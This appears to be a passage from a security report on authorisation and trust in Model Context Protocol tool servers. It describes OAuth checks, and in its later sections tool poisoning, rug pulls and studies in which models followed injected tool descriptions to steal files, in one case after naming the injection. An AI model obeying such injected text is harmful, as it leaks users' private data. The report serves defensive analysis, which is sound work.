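# Trust and authentication in AI agent tool systems after the client is authorised

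## What authorising a client to a tool server establishes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing and calling tools, such as a mailbox search or a database query. The model only produces text, and separate programs called tool servers carry out the calls. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the protocol's July 2026 revision, reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits.

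A tool server often provides access to private data, so it needs a way to decide which callers may have that data. Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorisation establishes what that party may do. MCP's detailed authorisation rules cover only the link between the agent's software and the tool server.

### The parties to one request

Ana works in customer support and asks an assistant on her laptop to summarise the new customer tickets. The application that runs the assistant is the host. Inside the host, a client connects to a tool server, which in this case runs elsewhere on the internet. The tool server offers a tool that fetches new tickets from her company's ticket service. The ticket service is the upstream service, meaning the system that the tool server calls to do its work. An authorisation server logs Ana in, asks for her consent and issues an access token, a credential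 that lets whoever holds it use a named service within set limits.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that different organisations often build and run the clients, the tool servers and the authorisation servers behind them. Ana's client may therefore connect to a tool server that the client's maker has never dealt with.

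MCP handles that meeting with OAuth, which lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, as when a web page asks whether an application may see someone's calendar. In OAuth's terms, Ana is the resource owner, the assistant's client is the OAuth client, and the tool server is the resource server, which accepts tokens but does not issue them. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, stresses that the client is not the owner and that its token only lends it Ana's authority for a limited time and purpose. The ticket service has no role in this exchange.

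### From the first refusal to the first ticket

**Discovery.** The client first sends its request without a credential. The tool server responds with HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized", and usually the address of a public file called the protected resource metadata. If the response gives no address, the client looks for the file in standard places on the same site. The file lists one or more authorisation servers whose tokens the tool server accepts. The client picks one and fetches a second file from it, which gives the addresses for login and token requests and lists the features that the authorisation server supports.

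Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to check the authorisation server's identifier, called its issuer. The client builds the address of the server's metadata file from an issuer, and the file must contain an identical one. If a file on an attacker's site gives an honest company's issuer, the client must discard it.

This whole chain depends on the tool server's address, which Ana or her administrator supplied. A file that the tool server itself publishes determines everything after that, including who will vouch for Ana. If the address is wrong, the later steps can all succeed against the wrong server.

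**Client registration.** The authorisation server must now identify the application requesting access, so that it can show Ana the application's name and send the login result to the right place. If the assistant's maker and the authorisation server already have a relationship, the client uses an identifier they agreed in advance. Otherwise, the preferred method is a client metadata document. The client's identifier is then a web address where its maker publishes a short file containing the identifier, the client's name and its redirect addresses, which are the places the authorisation server may send the browser after login. The authorisation server fetches the file, confirms that the identifier inside exactly matches the address, and checks that the redirect address in the login request is on the list. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) keeps an older method, dynamic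 client registration, as a fallback, in which the client sends its details to the authorisation server and receives a new identifier.

A client metadata document relies on control of a domain name. Trusting the domain is not enough to trust a desktop assistant like Ana's, although Parecki (2025), who helped to write the rules, says in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* that anyone who trusts the domain can trust the client. A desktop application often receives its login result at a local address on the user's machine, and another program on that machine can present the same public identifier and also listen at a local address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that metadata documents cannot prevent this impersonation by themselves. It requires the authorisation server to display the hostname of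 the redirect address and recommends an extra warning for local addresses.

A client that runs on a web server can do better by publishing a public key in the document and proving that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises OAuth. The version of 2 November 2026 recommends metadata documents for clients with a stable public web presence and warns that they serve other clients less well, such as software still under development on a laptop.

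**Consent.** The client opens Ana's browser at the login page. Its request includes the client's identity, the redirect address, the permissions it wants (called scopes in OAuth) and, in a field called `resource`, the tool server the token is for. The tool server can specify the necessary scopes in its initial refusal. Otherwise, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata, so a carelessly written list leads to a broad request. Permission to read tickets would be enough for Ana's summary. She logs in, sees the assistant's name and approves.

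In some companies, Ana would not see such a page. Parecki describes an optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, in which she signs in to the assistant once with her work account. When the client needs the tool server, it applies to the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins. The identity provider checks whether company policy allows support staff to use this assistant with this tool server and, if so, issues a temporary token, which the client exchanges for an access token. The company has then approved the access, and Ana may never have looked at that approval. Administrators can cut off access from one place.

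**The one-time code and its PKCE check.** After Ana approves, the authorisation server sends her browser back to the client's redirect address with a one-time code. The client then contacts the authorisation server directly and trades the code for a token. The code is exposed on its way through the browser, and a technique with the name Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes an intercepted code useless by itself. Before it opens the browser, the client generates a long random string, the verifier *v*, and computes a challenge *c*:

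*c* = SHA-256(*v*)

SHA-256 is a one-way function, which makes it easy to compute *c* from *v* but impractical to recover a long random *v* from *c*. The login request contains *c*, and the later request for the token contains *v*. The authorisation server hashes *v* and issues the token only if the result matches the *c* it stored with the code. A thief who has the code, or even both the code and *c*, cannot get the token without *v*. OAuth also has a "plain" variant in which *c* is the same as *v*, so anyone who sees the login request can finish the exchange. MCP clients must use the hashed variant whenever they technically can, and must abandon the login if the authorisation server does not advertise support for PKCE.

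PKCE checks that the party exchanging an authorisation code for a token is the same one that started the login, without establishing who that party is. An attacker can therefore pass the check by starting a login with their own verifier and persuading a user to complete it.

**The issuer check.** Ana's client may deal with many authorisation servers, and one of them may be malicious. In a mix-up attack, the malicious server gets the client to send it a code that an honest server issued. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, defines a countermeasure in which the authorisation server adds its issuer identifier to the redirect, in a parameter called `iss`. The client records the issuer it expects before it opens the browser, and compares that record with `iss`, character for character, before it sends the code anywhere.

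Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a client rejects a response that lacks the `iss` parameter if the authorisation server's metadata advertises support for it, and proceeds otherwise. Clients therefore lack this protection when the authorisation server has not adopted the parameter. The specification currently only recommends adoption, but states that a later revision is expected to make it compulsory.

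The client repeats its original request with the access token attached, as it must on every later request. The tool server checks that the token is valid and unexpired, that it comes from an authorisation server the tool server trusts, and that its audience, meaning the service it was issued for, is this tool server. If any check fails, the tool server replies with another 401. If the token passes but its scopes are too narrow, the tool server should reply with a 403 that names the missing scope, which the client can then request.

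The audience check matters because many services accept tokens from the same authorisation server. Suppose Ana also uses a calendar tool server run by a dishonest operator, and both it and the ticket tool server trust her company's authorisation server. Her client has to send the calendar server a token. Without an audience check, the operator could present that token to the ticket server and read the tickets. Dissanayaka regards this as the default outcome when tokens are not bound to an audience. MCP clients must send the `resource` field whether or not the authorisation server supports it, but only an authorisation server that supports it will tie the token to one service. Protection therefore depends largely on the tool server, which must reject any token that it cannot confirm was meant for it.

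### What each check proves, and to whom

| Check | Who makes it | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer in the metadata file | Client | The login details belong to the issuer whose address the client used |
| Client metadata document | Authorisation server | Whoever controls the domain published this name and these redirect addresses |
| Login and consent | Authorisation server | Someone able to log in as Ana approved these scopes |
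| Issuer in the redirect | Client | The response names the authorisation server that the client chose |
| PKCE | Authorisation server | The program redeeming the code holds the secret from the start of the login |
| Validity, audience and scope | Tool server | A trusted authorisation server issued this token for this tool server, and it covers the request |

After authorisation, the tool server has good evidence only that the sender of this request holds a live token, which a trusted authorisation server issued for this tool server under a grant in Ana's name and within certain scopes. The sender might not be Ana's assistant, because anyone holding the token can use it and a request with a stolen token looks legitimate. The specification therefore calls for secure storage and recommends short-lived tokens, which give a thief less time to use a stolen one.

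Authorisation establishes much less for the client. An encrypted web connection ties the tool server to a domain name, but none of the OAuth steps verifies how the server behaves. A dishonest operator can publish correct metadata, follow the login procedure exactly and accept only tokens with the right audience. Authorisation establishes nothing for the upstream ticket service, because no message in the exchange reaches it and the tool server is not allowed to forward Ana's token to it.

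Ana approved access once, on one screen, but the assistant may make hundreds of calls under that approval, including some she never imagined. Dissanayaka distinguishes between a valid grant and a wanted action, writing that OAuth "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

### From no rules to the revision of July 2026

Model Context Protocol (2024), the protocol's initial specification of 5 November 2024, left authentication and authorisation out of its core. It let clients and servers negotiate their own schemes and invited ideas for a common one.

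On 26 March 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a framework based on OAuth 2.1. The framework made PKCE compulsory for all clients, recommended dynamic client registration, and allowed a tool server to act as its own authorisation server. It was optional, and these requirements applied only to implementers who chose to support it, so Zhou and colleagues overstate its force when they describe OAuth as mandatory for web connections from that date.

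The 18 June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol classed tool servers as resource servers and required clients to name the intended recipient of each token, so that malicious servers could not obtain tokens meant for other servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Tool servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in, because a dedicated authorisation server did both (Parecki, 2025).

Registration took longer to sort out. Parecki explains that no developer can register an application by hand with each of the some 2,000 servers in the MCP registry, and that dynamic registration had solved this by letting any client register itself. Authorisation servers then had to run a public registration service, protect it from abuse and store a growing number of records, with no clear rule for when a record was old enough to delete. If a server did delete one, the client could not find out,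 and its user could be stuck. Some clients registered again at every login, so the records accumulated faster. On 25 November 2025 Model Context Protocol (2025) added client metadata documents as a recommended alternative.

The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it deprecates dynamic registration in favour of client metadata documents, and the accompanying policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months before removal. The revision also requires clients to check the issuer whenever the issuer parameter is present. Lauber (2026) proposed this change in March, in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, as a defence against mix-up attacks.

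A further rule ties a client's own credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* requires the client to store those credentials under the issuer's identifier and to register again if the tool server's metadata points to a different authorisation server. Without this rule, a tool server could change one line of its metadata and cause a careless client to send a secret issued by one authorisation server to another. Client metadata documents avoid this problem because the client's identifier is a public address that works with any authorisation server.

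Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that the revision brings no fundamentally new concepts and mainly makes existing trust relationships explicit. That seems right, and it also limits what the hardening achieves. The issuer check and the credential rule both establish which authorisation server the client is dealing with, but neither governs what the tool server does after it accepts a token.

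Developers also take time to implement published rules. In January 2026, two months after the November revision, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) still described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented.

### Servers outside the rules

Authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol, so a tool server can offer its tools to anyone who connects and comply fully. The November 2025 specification recommends the OAuth rules for connections over the web, and the July 2026 text keeps that wording.

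The host starts a local tool server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it directly through standard input and output (stdio). The specification advises such servers not to follow the OAuth rules and to take their credentials from the environment instead, which is the group of settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. If Ana's tool server ran on her laptop, she or an administrator might put a key for the ticket service in those settings. There would be no login sequence or audience check, so whoever installed the program would have made the whole trust decision at that point.

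Zhou and colleagues measured how many remote servers request credentials. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, for traces of the protocol such as its characteristic header and method names, and found 28,715 distinct combinations of network address and port. They then used a script to send each one the protocol's opening handshake, and counted the 7,973 that replied in the proper form as live servers. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 of these and found one false positive.

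Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) relied on a static token or API key. These are fixed secrets, typically set up by hand, that give users no standard way to log in and consent. All 119 OAuth servers that the team could test end to end had at least one authentication flaw.

The team checked a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them, so the 40.55% figure doesn't mean that two in five tool servers leak private data. But one was a company's internal customer-records system, whose operator had left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Ana's tickets contain similar data.

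The search could also miss servers behind firewalls, inside private networks or behind content delivery networks (intermediaries between a website and its visitors), and a cautious company might well put a ticket tool server there. By design, the search could not reach local servers. Some of the 7,973 servers may belong to the same service. Among 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, the team later set aside 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of one deployment. The shares describe publicly indexed endpoints and are not weighted by how many people use each one. Anyone repeating the search would need a different probe, because the July revision removed the handshake the script relied on.

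### Ana's request after every check has passed

Suppose the tool server at Ana's company follows the July 2026 revision, each check in the sequence succeeds, and the request for new tickets goes through.

The tool server that Ana approved some weeks ago may now run different code or describe its tools to the model differently. Her grant would still work, so it doesn't establish that the server is unchanged. To fetch the tickets, the server has to authenticate to the ticket service. It might do so on Ana's behalf, with access only to her tickets, or through its own account, which can read every customer's file. Her token doesn't determine which. If a hundred of her colleagues use the same tool server at the same time, something has to keep their requests separate from hers. When a list of tickets comes back, the client also needs some basis for believing that it is complete, current and unaltered.

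Customers write the tickets, so anyone who can open one can put text in front of Ana's assistant, including injected instructions meant to make the model act against her wishes. The model reads this text alongside her request for a summary. If it follows the instructions, its next call carries Ana's valid token with the correct audience. The token's scope may well cover the call too, in which case the tool server has no grounds to reject it.

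## Whether a tool server is still the one the user approved

When Ana approved the ticket tool server, she saw a name. That name could have referred to a registry entry, a network address, a program, or a set of tool definitions (the names, descriptions and input formats that a server presents to the model). Different people can control these four things, and any one can change while the others stay the same.

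### A name, an address, a program and a list of tools

The official MCP registry is a public directory in which anyone can publish a server under a name. An entry can list a short description, the packages to install and the web addresses where the server runs. It shows that whoever controls the name published those details, but not that anybody reviewed the server. In *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the registry, Kraishan (2026) notes that it largely lacks the signing, proof of origin and automated malware review that older software registries built up over a decade. The registry's format also has no field for tool definitions, so an entry does not show the text the model will read.

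Ana's client reaches a remote server over TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. The server presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the holder of a particular key controls the domain name. Ana can then be confident that her client has reached that domain and that nobody altered the traffic on the way. But the certificate proves nothing about the program that answers. An intruder who replaced the software on the machine could use the existing certificate, and a new owner of the domain could get another one.

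If the server runs on Ana's laptop, she has the program, and her client could record a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the package's exact contents. With a remote server, she never receives the program. Kraishan traced 79.4% of registered servers to a source repository on GitHub, but nothing confirms that a running service uses the code in its repository. Most registry entries now offer a remote server. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) counted 49,562 current entries on 24 October 2026, of which 31,326 had a usable web address.

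The server sends its tool definitions when the client asks for them. TLS shows that they came from the right domain, but the server can send a different list next time. A definition also carries no proof of who wrote it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who copies a reputable document scanner's name, description and input format, along with its company's name. The user then sees two identical tools, or the client drops one arbitrarily, for example based on the order in which it found them.

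Existing software handles such name collisions inconsistently. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested frameworks, the code libraries that developers use to connect models to tool servers. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name. In five other frameworks, the connecting code either failed or dropped one of the two definitions.

### How a hostile definition acts before any tool call

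After connecting, the client requests the server's list of tools. The framework copies each tool's description into the model's context, the text the model reads before producing any output. Descriptions are free text with no length limit. Shaikh and Montaruli traced these descriptions through the source code of eleven frameworks and found that none checked their content.

The model needs the tool descriptions to decide which tool suits a request, so before it makes its first call for Ana, it has read text from every connected server alongside her question. If a description contains injected instructions, the model may follow them without ever calling the tool they came with. The instructions might direct it to open a private file with another server's tool and include the contents in a later call. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are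 AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, warn that an agent can complete a harmful step before the user realises it has called any tool.

Descriptions of individual input fields reach the model in the same way, and they matter most when it fills in the details of a call. Ana would have little reason to read them, even if her assistant showed her the main description.

### How a server can change after approval

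A server can also win approval with harmless tool definitions and replace them later, which is known as a rug pull. An MCP server can notify the client that its list of tools has changed. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that this notification only prompts the client to refresh its stored copy. The protocol doesn't require the client to ask the user again, and a hostile server can choose not to send the notification.

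The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined request the tool list at most once per session, and none compares it with an earlier list. A poisoned tool description could therefore take effect the next time Ana opens her assistant, under the permission she granted weeks ago.

Some changes to a server leave its tool definitions the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists new code behind the same interface, a compromised software dependency, a move to an attacker's address, and a series of small changes that would each look harmless.

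Some widely used products have kept applying a user's approval after the thing approved had changed. In the code editor Cursor, a flaw named MCPoison let an attacker keep running commands through a server configuration the user had approved once. A flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, let an attacker put malicious code behind a harmless command the user had already allowed. Both makers issued fixes, according to Huang and colleagues.

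### The registry census of September 2026

Kraishan measured how often registered servers change. Kraishan's census covered all 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions in the official registry in August 2026. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next to find changes in the description, the packages and the remote addresses.

Of these 8,900 servers, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed at least one of the three. Of all 8,900, 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the names and identifiers stayed the same. For 370 servers (4.2%), the remote address in the registry entry moved to a different host under the same registry name. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review at installation could be out of date the same day.

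The 40.6% figure counts every edit to a server's description as silent, even a corrected spelling mistake, and 36.4% of the servers had edited theirs. These are edits to the server's blurb in the directory, not to the tool descriptions that go to the model. The registry doesn't store tool descriptions, so its data can't show how often they change.

The 370 moves are the closest thing to a rug pull that can be seen in the registry. Kraishan writes that "most are surely routine migrations" and does not call them attacks. But an attacker who took over an entry would leave the same record as a company that changed its hosting provider.

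Whether such a move affects Ana depends on her client. If the client stored the address when she installed the server, it will keep using the old host until it looks the name up again. If it follows the move, the authorisation rules give her some protection. Her token's audience is the old address, so the client needs a new token for the new host, and Ana will probably see another login page. New definitions at the old address don't require a new token or login.

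Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 of the servers for 31 patterns that suggest security weaknesses. The scanner reported at least one high-severity finding in 11.1% of these servers. Most of these findings concerned servers open to the network without authentication. Only 0.68% of servers appeared to forward callers' tokens to other services.

Servers with silent changes had more high-severity findings. The census expresses the difference as an odds ratio:

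OR = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₁ is the share of servers with a high-severity finding among those that changed silently, and *p*₀ is the share among those that did not. Across the 6,699 scanned servers with several versions, the ratio was 2.96 (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Kraishan suggests that both the changes and the weaknesses reflect immature development practices, which would make frequent silent changes an easily checked warning sign. The comparison can't establish a cause. It also doesn't adjust for the size or age of the code, although larger and older projects had more findings in a separate analysis.

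One person checked the scanner's accuracy by hand, on 294 findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing. Only 56% of the findings were real. After correcting for the scanner's errors, Kraishan estimates that roughly 7.6% of servers have a high-severity weakness. Because only one person rated the cases, it is unknown whether a second would have judged them differently. That uncertainty affects the weakness figures and the odds ratio, but not the counts of changed entries, which come from comparing the records directly.

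Ana can't rely on popularity to choose a safe server. A project's GitHub stars had essentially no rank correlation (0.008) with its number of findings, although projects with more stars had somewhat fewer high-severity findings in a model that held size and age fixed.

### How common poisoned definitions are

The census found no poisoned definitions. A year earlier, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers and reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of them (about 104).

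The two studies covered different servers. Hasan and colleagues published in June 2025, and the registry's earliest record dates from that September. The studies' methods more likely explain the difference in results, though servers could have become cleaner in between.

Kraishan's scanner used four narrow patterns for openly hostile text, such as an order to hide an action from the user or to ignore earlier instructions. It would miss disguised instructions. It also deliberately skipped defensive wording, such as a warning never to treat some text as an instruction. The scanner found no poisoning, so the manual check had no poisoning cases from which to estimate the scanner's accuracy.

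Its coverage was also thinner than the headline suggests. The poisoning patterns applied to tool definitions that the scanner had recovered from source code, and it recovered definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. When a search finds zero cases among *n*, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval that Kraishan uses is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

This gives the census's limit of 0.027% for all 14,353 servers and about 0.09% for 4,238 repositories, so limited coverage can't explain a gap as wide as 5.5%.

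False alarms could explain why Hasan and colleagues flagged 5.5% of servers. They used a scanner built for MCP together with a general code-analysis tool, and software of this kind often flags honest descriptions. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their own simple scanner on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, it flagged nine (7.2%), six of which merely advised the model to use a neighbouring tool. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, found suspicious definitions in only 18 servers across four other registries, and concluded that the developers of five had just referred to other tools, unaware of the risk. A scanner with an error rate similar to Shaikh and Montaruli's could flag 5.5% of servers even if none of them contained an attack, though this doesn't prove that Hasan's scanner did so.

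One also can't confirm from source code what a running server sends. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to check live definitions on 179 remote servers from two directories. Of the 76 that were reachable, 63 required a login before listing their tools and six failed to connect. The remaining seven passed the scan, but that is far too few for an estimate.

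Openly poisoned definitions are probably rare in public registries. Disguised ones, and ones that appear only after a login, could be more common without any of these studies detecting them.

### What applications do with a poisoned definition

For *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues connected seven AI applications to their own hostile server in November 2025. They made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers, and used poisoned definitions to attempt four kinds of harm. They rated a result safe if the attack failed, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it succeeded undetected.

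| Application | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Creating a deceptive link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
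| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Five of the seven applications accepted definitions without examining them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, only partly checked them. Many of the results were safe because the model itself refused to follow the hostile text. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a terminal, where a link can't hide its destination behind harmless-looking text.

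Huang and colleagues say they used the same model in every application except Gemini CLI, and conclude from this that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. But according to their own list of versions, Cursor ran several models under its default setting, and Langflow ran a different Claude model from the others. Cursor's four failures may therefore be partly due to its models. The tested versions are also a year old.

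Shaikh and Montaruli varied the software and the model separately. In July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, through eleven frameworks and one provider's bare interface, for a total of 9,720 combinations. In each one, the model had access to an honest server with file and web tools and a hostile server with poisoned text. They also planted a fake secret for the attack to steal.

The attack succeeded in 2,113 combinations, or 22.9% of those that produced a result. The secret reached the researchers' collecting server in 255 cases, and in another 487 something contacted that server without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the model made the call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the server. Earlier benchmarks had generally counted the call alone as a success.

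Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the twelve software set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed because of incidental features of their design. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects duplicate names, which 14 of the scenarios relied on. AG2's was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model had requested it. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%, which Shaikh and Montaruli attribute to its presenting tools to the model as program code.

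Those averages understate the role of the framework. The success rate for one model, Llama 4 Maverick, varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups. A developer who has already chosen a model may still get a much higher or lower success rate depending on the framework.

In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as an injection but still carried out the instruction. The best models' low failure rates may understate their vulnerability, because the scenarios drew on published techniques that could have appeared in the models' training data.

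Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations, all of which declined to treat them as flaws. Microsoft replied that an attacker must already control the server and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. That position is reasonable for a server that a company runs itself, but weaker for one approved from a public directory, because its definitions may have changed since the approval. The maintainers of the protocol's development kit answered that the host should review tool calls, but a person reviewing a call sees the proposed action and not the description that prompted it.

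### Holding a server to what the user approved

A client can detect new definitions without anyone else's help by pinning them on first use. When Ana approves the server, her client computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the complete set of definitions *D*₀ and stores it. When a later list *D*ₜ arrives, the client accepts it without question only if

*H*(*D*ₜ) = *H*(*D*₀)

A client can pin a server's tool definitions by storing a hash of their text when the user approves them. Any later change to the text gives a different hash, and the client can then block the tools or alert the user. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this for descriptions and input formats. Kraishan recommends similar pins for the server's host and for the digests of installed packages. A client needs both kinds because the definitions can change while the host stays the same, and the code can change without any change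 to the definitions.

Even using both kinds of pinning leaves a gap with a remote server. The operator can replace the program while keeping the address and definitions identical, and Ana's client has no package to check. Pinning also trusts the first version it records, so if the server was hostile when Ana approved it, her client will keep accepting the hostile text. Honest operators also move servers and rewrite definitions, so most alarms will be false. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed on the public internet had disappeared three days later.

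Bhatt and colleagues also propose signatures in their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). The provider signs each definition with a private key, and the client verifies the signature with the matching public key. The client rejects the definition if the signature is invalid, and otherwise compares the version and hash with the ones the user approved. It asks the user to approve the definition again if the version is newer, or if the content has changed under the same version number. A separate policy covers older versions, which an attacker might bring back to exploit a known flaw.

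A signature can expose an impostor if the client knows which key belongs to the real provider. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that keys could come with the application, from a trusted registry or through a certificate system. Someone would then have to run that system, protect the keys and withdraw stolen ones. ETDI would help only if both tool providers and client developers adopted it. Bhatt and colleagues support the scheme with an analysis of the design and a working prototype, but they report no trials against attackers.

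In one of the ETDI paper's examples, a user approves a wallpaper tool, and its provider later changes the program to search the user's documents for financial information but keeps the old version number to avoid a new prompt. ETDI requires a new version for any change in what a tool does, but only the provider knows that the program has changed. If the provider leaves the signed definition unchanged, the signature stays valid and the client can't detect the change. A definition may include a hash of the technical interface behind the tool, but the program can start copying documents without changing that interface. The signature also doesn't cover the results that the tool returns.

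Kraishan mainly proposes that the registry store tool definitions with every version and publish the differences in machine-readable form. Researchers could then see how definitions change across thousands of servers, and a client could compare the list it receives with the public record. That comparison is essential because a server could publish harmless definitions and send different ones to the model. The registry would not cover private servers that aren't listed there, and Ana's company might well run its ticket server that way.

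All of these methods require a decision about what to do when something has changed. Kraishan proposes that clients treat a move to another host as a breaking change that needs fresh consent. If a tool's definition changes, a client could show Ana the old and new text side by side. She would have to read it, understand how a model might interpret it and still be paying attention after many harmless updates. Huang and colleagues describe users who approve requests out of habit, and approval windows in Claude Desktop and Cline that hide part of a long value until the user scrolls sideways. A company could instead have an administrator review each change once for all staff, which would cause some delay.

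Asking for consent again after a change doesn't protect against a server that was hostile from the start, because it doesn't need to change. The only protection is a review before the first approval. An automatic scan can do part of this review. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and missed the others because the hostile text used different wording or another language, or was outside the description. A human reviewer can do better with the source code, if the operator provides it. For a remote server, the reviewer must still take the operator's word that the server runs that code.

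## How tool servers prove themselves to the services behind them

Ana's access token is valid only at the tool server. The tickets are in the ticket service, which also needs to verify who is asking and can't rely on a token whose audience is the tool server, so the tool server needs another credential. Whoever sets up the server chooses that credential, often without Ana's knowledge, and the choice determines how many customers' files the server can open while it works for her.

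### What the July 2026 rules settle

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 security rules cover the connection between a tool server and an upstream service in one short paragraph. The tool server may act as an OAuth client to the upstream service. It uses a separate token there, issued by the upstream service's authorisation server, and must not pass through the token it received from the client.

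Only the ban on passthrough is mandatory. The word "may" lets a developer use an API key or a database password instead of OAuth. The rules also don't specify where the tool server keeps its upstream credential or whether its requests identify Ana to the upstream service. The July revision didn't change this. The six authorisation changes Tabata describes all concern how the client interacts with tool servers and their authorisation servers.

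The software developer peteski22 (2025) objected in *MCP's Identity Crisis* that the June 2025 version of MCP forbade token passthrough without providing a standard way for servers to authenticate to upstream services, so even official implementations failed to comply. That complaint is now partly out of date, because the November 2025 revision added a way to send users to an upstream login page. It still applies to a server that must work while its user is away and has no stored login.

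The second hop is common. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they could test (68.07%) also acted as OAuth clients to an outside platform. Their sample leaves out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, so it provides little evidence about internal servers like the one Ana uses.

Tool servers usually authenticate to the services behind them in one of four ways. In the table, the issuer is the party that created the credential, the subject is the account whose rights it carries, and the actor is a party named in the credential as using those rights for the subject.

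| Arrangement | Issuer | Audience | Subject | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key or service account | Ticket service | Ticket service | The tool server's own account | None |
| Token passthrough | Company's authorisation server | Tool server | Ana | None |
| Separate login for each user | Ticket service's authorisation server | Ticket service | Ana | None |
| Token exchange | An authorisation server that the ticket service trusts | Ticket service | Ana | Tool server, if the issuer includes it |

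### A shared key or service account

An administrator creates an account for the tool server in the ticket service, generates a key and pastes it into the tool server's settings. From then on, every request reaches the ticket service under that one account, whether Ana or a colleague made it.

The ticket service then cannot limit Ana to her own customers. The tool server has to do so in its own code, by reading her identity from the token she presented and filtering the tickets to match. If a developer forgets the filter in one tool out of ten, that tool will return any customer's tickets to any user. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority can get it to act for them. The ticket service's logs show the same account for every request, so an investigator would also need the tool server's logs, and those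 would have to record which user each call was for.

Anyone who steals the key can read everything the account can read for as long as the key works. These keys often don't expire, and replacing one interrupts every user of the tool server.

These credentials do leak. NHIMG, a site about the identities of machines and software, cites a count of 24,008 unique secrets exposed in MCP configuration files during 2025, though the figure doesn't show how many still worked. Kraishan searched the source code of registered servers for carelessly handled secrets and flagged 99 of 14,353 servers (0.69%). Most were false alarms, and the corrected figure is 0.26%. A few of the credentials looked live, and Kraishan reported them privately to the hosting platform and the services that had issued them.

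A shared account is a reasonable choice for data that every user may see anyway, such as a product catalogue, and for jobs that run overnight with nobody logged in. It also takes the least effort to set up, which probably explains why it is used where it fits less well. The e-commerce platform commercetools (2026) runs tool servers for its customers and lets them choose between two modes. In the default mode, agents authenticate with a shared API client and can reach every tool the customer has configured. In the other mode, each user signs in with an existing account, and the server offers only the configured tools that this user's permissions allow. Because commercetools runs both the tool server and the system behind it, a single setting determines whose permissions apply.

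### Forwarding the client's token

A tool server that uses passthrough copies Ana's token from the incoming request into its own request to the ticket service. It needs no upstream credential of its own and stores nothing. The ticket service treats the request as Ana's and applies her permissions.

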